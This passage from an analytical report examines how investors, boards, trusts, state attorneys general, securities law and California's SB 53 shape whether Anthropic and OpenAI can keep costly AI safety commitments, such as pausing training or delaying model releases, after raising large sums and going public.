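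A company's cash therefore determines how long it could survive a pause, while the cost of the pause depends on its fixed commitments. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that Anthropic raised another $107 billion in November from its IPO and a private share sale. With the $131 billion it already held, it had about $238 billion. If its revenue stopped and it paid only its listed commitments, evenly within each period, the money would last almost two and a half years. But a pause would save little of the roughly $194 million a day in payments due this year.

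Anthropic could reduce the cost of a pause by moving idle computers to serving customers or to safety research, and its largest suppliers might renegotiate to protect their own shares in the company. It took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company planned its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expected. Because it planned for weak demand, Anthropic could probably get through a short pause.

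Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations. Those obligations are difficult to reconcile with its 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could pause. That promise does not appear among the governance commitments in the July 2026 policy. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

The contracts cannot fully explain the policy change, because many of them may have been signed after it. Anthropic was already taking on such obligations before the change, though, having announced a $30 billion purchase from Microsoft three months earlier, in November 2025. Keeping the promise to pause would have given a company a reason to sign shorter contracts, and dropping the promise weakened that reason.

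### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has kept at least one restriction despite serious consequences. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and talks collapsed in late February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

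According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, sued, and told the court that billions of dollars of that year's revenue were at risk. In late March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation and both orders, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. A second, parallel designation survived an appeal and was still in force in June.

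Government pressure probably does not explain why Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, even though the rewrite came in the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon. The rewrite changed when Anthropic would build stronger models, but the Pentagon's demands were about how customers could use Claude.

The refusal counts against the claim that investors wear down every commitment, because Anthropic had just raised $30 billion from them. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that only outside enforcement protects a promise, because management could have dropped the restriction without any outsider's consent. Investors did not punish the company, which more than doubled in value by May, though fast-growing sales probably explain most of that rise. *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026) put its annual rate of revenue at $47 billion, compared with $10 billion earned the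 year before.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* offers a reason why this restriction lasted when the promise to pause did not. Customers could see the refusal, and some wanted a supplier that would stand by its terms, but nobody would pay extra for a decision to delay training that they could not see. The argument fits both cases, but two are not enough to establish it.

In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was among at least six companies that had raised concerns with officials. Investors may therefore press for caution, although Amazon's motives are unclear because it also sells its own AI services.

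### The delays at OpenAI

OpenAI confidentially filed for an IPO in June 2026, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not go public that year. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of safety. Altman said that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company".

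If Altman meant this, he shared the worry that public shareholders weaken safety commitments. But OpenAI had been leaning towards delaying its IPO since June, before the Hugging Face incident became public. The New York Times reported then that a main consideration was SpaceX, whose shares had jumped after its IPO and quickly tumbled, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to wait. Staying private also leaves OpenAI dependent on private investors, who have already obtained conditions from it. The delay is therefore weak evidence for or against the worry about public shareholders.

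In September, while preparing for its November IPO, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators permanent access to the company on the same terms as employees. This was a stronger commitment than any outside testing it had offered before, and it came when the company was seeking more investors than ever.

OpenAI's model delays are better evidence than its IPO delay because each held back something the company could have sold. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He added that its requests for information had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers.

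Outsiders cannot tell whether the delays cost OpenAI much revenue without knowing how long they lasted. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, according to *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC*, so it could more easily afford a long delay after that.

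## Who can enforce AI companies' commitments once shares are sold

OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised enormous sums, but different people can hold each company to its commitments. OpenAI's safety committee kept its power to hold back models because two state officials insisted on it. Anthropic did not need any outsider's consent when it rewrote its promise to pause, and it changed its arrangements again for its IPO.

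### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI planned its restructuring while investors were making some of their money conditional on a simpler capital structure. In December 2024 it proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business and the nonprofit fund charitable work in health, education and science. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

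Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024 and coordinated it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, and in October both officials agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and compares the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome.

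| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the mission outranks profit | In all decisions | Nowhere | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors, can remove them, and can veto safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control of the business | Almost none | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 concessions |
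| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | Only through its powers over safety and directors |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if OpenAI grows enough |

OpenAI's restructuring removed the limit on investors' profits and ended the nonprofit's control over most of the business, but the nonprofit kept far more power than OpenAI had first proposed. This supports the view that law and control rights matter, because the company had to satisfy officials whom investors could not outvote. Campaigners and former employees were also pressing OpenAI, so the officials may not be the only reason the nonprofit kept that power. Investors accepted the result, which suggests that they did not need control over safety decisions to invest.

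### What OpenAI's foundation controls

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares, separate from its ordinary shares, that let it appoint and remove directors of the business. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board.

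Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. While the foundation owns 26%, the others would need about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds. If OpenAI sold enough new shares to give new investors 51% of the company, the foundation's stake would fall to about 13%, and the others would need only 76%. Investors could then remove a cautious director, but the foundation would still appoint the replacement.

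On safety and security matters, directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of other public benefit corporations have to balance the two. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter, the committee's chair, may attend the business's board meetings but not sit on that board. He testified that the committee formally asked for two delays, which shows that it has used its power.

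The attorneys general can monitor and enforce these terms. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least once a quarter, and OpenAI must give their offices 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to give up any of its powers. The attorneys general could also act if the committee approved a dangerous release for commercial reasons, because its members owe a duty to the public that members of the public cannot enforce themselves. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI is weaker. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would legally bind the company only if OpenAI put it in the certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document.

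### Doubts about the foundation's independence

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed how OpenAI had carried out the agreements. Kolter was still the only foundation director who did not also sit on the board of the business. OpenAI had until late October to add a second such director, but the two it appointed in July had joined both boards. Both also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The overlap between the boards weakens the foundation's power to remove directors of the business, because its own directors would have to remove themselves.

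The safety committee's members work part-time, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help them. OpenAI had not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders did not know what the committee could veto. OpenAI had also not released the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's powers. After that summer's security incident, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but outsiders could not tell whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs.

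Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of work differently when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. Asked whether the foundation employed safety researchers, he said that the business "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". The campaigners took this as a sign that the foundation's leaders were overlooking its duty to supervise, but the foundation can supervise safety work without doing any itself.

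The agreements require OpenAI to report publicly on its mission every year, which should provide more evidence. The first report was due about a year after the restructuring, and the campaigners asked OpenAI to use it to explain the committee's powers and when it had used them. California's attorney general was also still investigating OpenAI in July 2026, according to Aguilar and Bracy.

The foundation's shares were also worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would cost it about $10 billion. The foundation will receive more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain thinks this could make it favour speed. Tenfold growth over 15 years requires about 17% a year, so one delay of a few months would rarely decide whether the foundation gets those shares. The mission-only rule forbids the committee to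 consider such gains, but it is hard to check whether its members did.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general negotiated its structure. It created its own check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. In the original design, the trustees' Class T shares let them elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors.

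Anthropic dropped its promise to pause that same month. The trust's right to elect most of the board therefore did not preserve the promise, although the trustees may have agreed with the change. The right also did not guarantee the trust's directors a majority in practice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), one of them resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break ties.

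According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the trust works mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, and has no authority over daily management or strategy. loops adds that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives its directors a chance to object.

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Ben & Jerry's independent directors also chose their successors, but Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the money. Anthropic's trust has a stronger legal position because it elects most of the board that oversees the whole company.

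Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in office at the IPO came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees might choose sensible directors yet be slow to notice that a technical safeguard had weakened.

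### How Anthropic changed its structure for the IPO

Before the IPO, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes. The company prepared to give them some to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

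| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, with at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors, one of them subject to an extra approval | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few limited matters | No |
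| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the co-founders can pick all three. Private investors with preferred shares had previously elected one of them, so they lost a reserved seat just as Anthropic raised more money than ever. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic had asked shareholders to approve the founders' control.

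Investors now often accept such terms. In 2025, 41% of US IPOs had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This is consistent with Ewens and Malenko's finding that founders keep more control when capital is plentiful.

Unlike ten-vote shares, which lose voting power as a company sells more stock, the Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many shares Anthropic sells. It ends only when fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The co-founders own roughly 10% of Anthropic, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. That would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. They would then lose less of their own money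 from a costly safety delay, but also less from a disaster.

It is harder to tell who can overrule the trust. Anthropic's charter before the IPO had no clause that let shareholders do so, and loops concluded that any such power must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public in early October. Mowshowitz read the October filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' shares would also break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

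If Mowshowitz is right, employees are the trust's main protection against the founders. Some joined Anthropic because of its mission and might defend the trust. But employees who own ordinary shares would lose money from a long delay, just as OpenAI's staff stood to lose money when the board dismissed Altman.

Public investors could gain influence if the founders deadlocked, because the Class F votes follow the split among Class A votes when a majority of the founders cannot agree. In a deadlock over a safety delay, Class A shareholders would in effect decide the general vote. They could then elect three directors, but the trust would still choose the other four.

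### What a prospectus makes a company answerable for

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue the company if the prospectus misstates or leaves out an important fact. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose a prospectus describes four weeks of safety tests before every release, but the company tests for only one. When the truth comes out, the share price falls from $83 to $70. Someone who bought at $83 can claim up to $13 a share.

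If the company tested for four weeks at the time of the IPO but cuts the tests a year later, this claim fails because the prospectus was accurate. Investors could still sue if the company misled them in later statements, but they would usually have to prove that it did so knowingly or recklessly. A person harmed by the poorly tested model could not use either rule, because both protect people who trade the shares.

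Courts also tend to dismiss claims about vague statements, such as "we are committed to safety", because investors should not rely on them. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its safety promises general and to warn that they may change. Securities law makes companies describe their safety work more accurately, but it can discourage them from making specific promises.

Disclosure can also protect companies that act cautiously. Anthropic described its directors' public-benefit duty on the cover of its filing. Investors who bought shares after reading this would struggle to argue that they had been deceived if safety concerns later caused a delay. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing understated how much Anthropic would be willing to sacrifice for safety, so a very expensive delay might still surprise them.

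### What public shareholders and suppliers can do

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can still sell. A falling share price matters to a company that will need more money, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing power than it has already ordered.

Delaware law also lets the owners of 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed, sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the company's public purpose. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would have been enough, so a charity or a small fund could afford enough shares to sue. It would probably lose, because the law protects an informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest unless no sensible person would have approved it. The same protection would help directors defend a costly safety delay against investors who wanted faster profits.

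Suppliers can influence Anthropic without votes. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the IPO, all in nonvoting shares. Zinner notes that suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent, but does not claim that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. The chip maker AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic deployed its chips, and paid half at the IPO. A pause that slowed deployment could delay the remaining $2.5 billion. That is about 2% of the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its IPO and private sale, so this contract gives AMD little power over a safety decision.

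### California's law on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. The framework therefore has some of the force of a licence condition, although the company can change it without the regulator's consent.

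The penalties are small for the companies involved. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A $1 million fine would not persuade a company to keep a promise that cost it billions. A lawsuit might do more, because it could reveal internal records and worry customers.

The law gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the state can enforce. OpenAI did this when it wrote a narrower document alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain reports that some critics think the release of the model GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's AI safety laws. A detailed framework makes such accusations easier, which gives companies another reason to write a vague one.

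No authority could directly enforce the voluntary frameworks before SB 53, so even a narrow legal document added some protection. The law would have weakened companies' commitments overall only if it had led them to let the voluntary documents lapse or make them vaguer. OpenAI let its Preparedness Framework fall out of date, but the framework's yearly review was already overdue before OpenAI published the narrower legal document. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to promise less by setting minimum safeguards, instead of mainly enforcing whatever each company chooses to write.

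### Could new investors end a costly safety delay?

Suppose a company postpones releasing a model for safety reasons, at a cost of $3 billion, and the people who have just bought most of its ordinary shares want it released immediately.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can impose the delay | Managers, the board or the foundation's safety committee | Managers or the board |
| Can the new investors vote to end it? | No, but with two-thirds of the votes they could remove up to a third of the directors in a year | No, because Class A shares carry less than half the votes |
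| Who can end it | The safety committee if it imposed the delay, otherwise managers or the board | Managers or the board |
| Who outside the company could challenge that decision | The attorneys general, if the committee gave way for commercial reasons | California's attorney general, if it broke the published framework |

Neither group of investors could end the delay by voting. New investors at Google or SpaceX couldn't either, because the founders' ten-vote shares outweigh theirs. But those companies have no trust or foundation with the power to object if a founder wants to release the model. Anthropic's founders would face a board mostly chosen by the trust, unless they and the employees overruled the trust. At OpenAI, the foundation's committee could continue the delay even if the chief executive and all the investors opposed it.

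Investors could still refuse to provide more money. Anthropic could resist for longer because it has so much cash. OpenAI has agreed to investors' conditions before, and its directors could face the same threat again. Even under the rule that they consider only the mission, directors could conclude in good faith that OpenAI must release the model because it cannot make AI safe if it runs out of money. An attorney general would find it hard to prove that their real concern was the shareholders.
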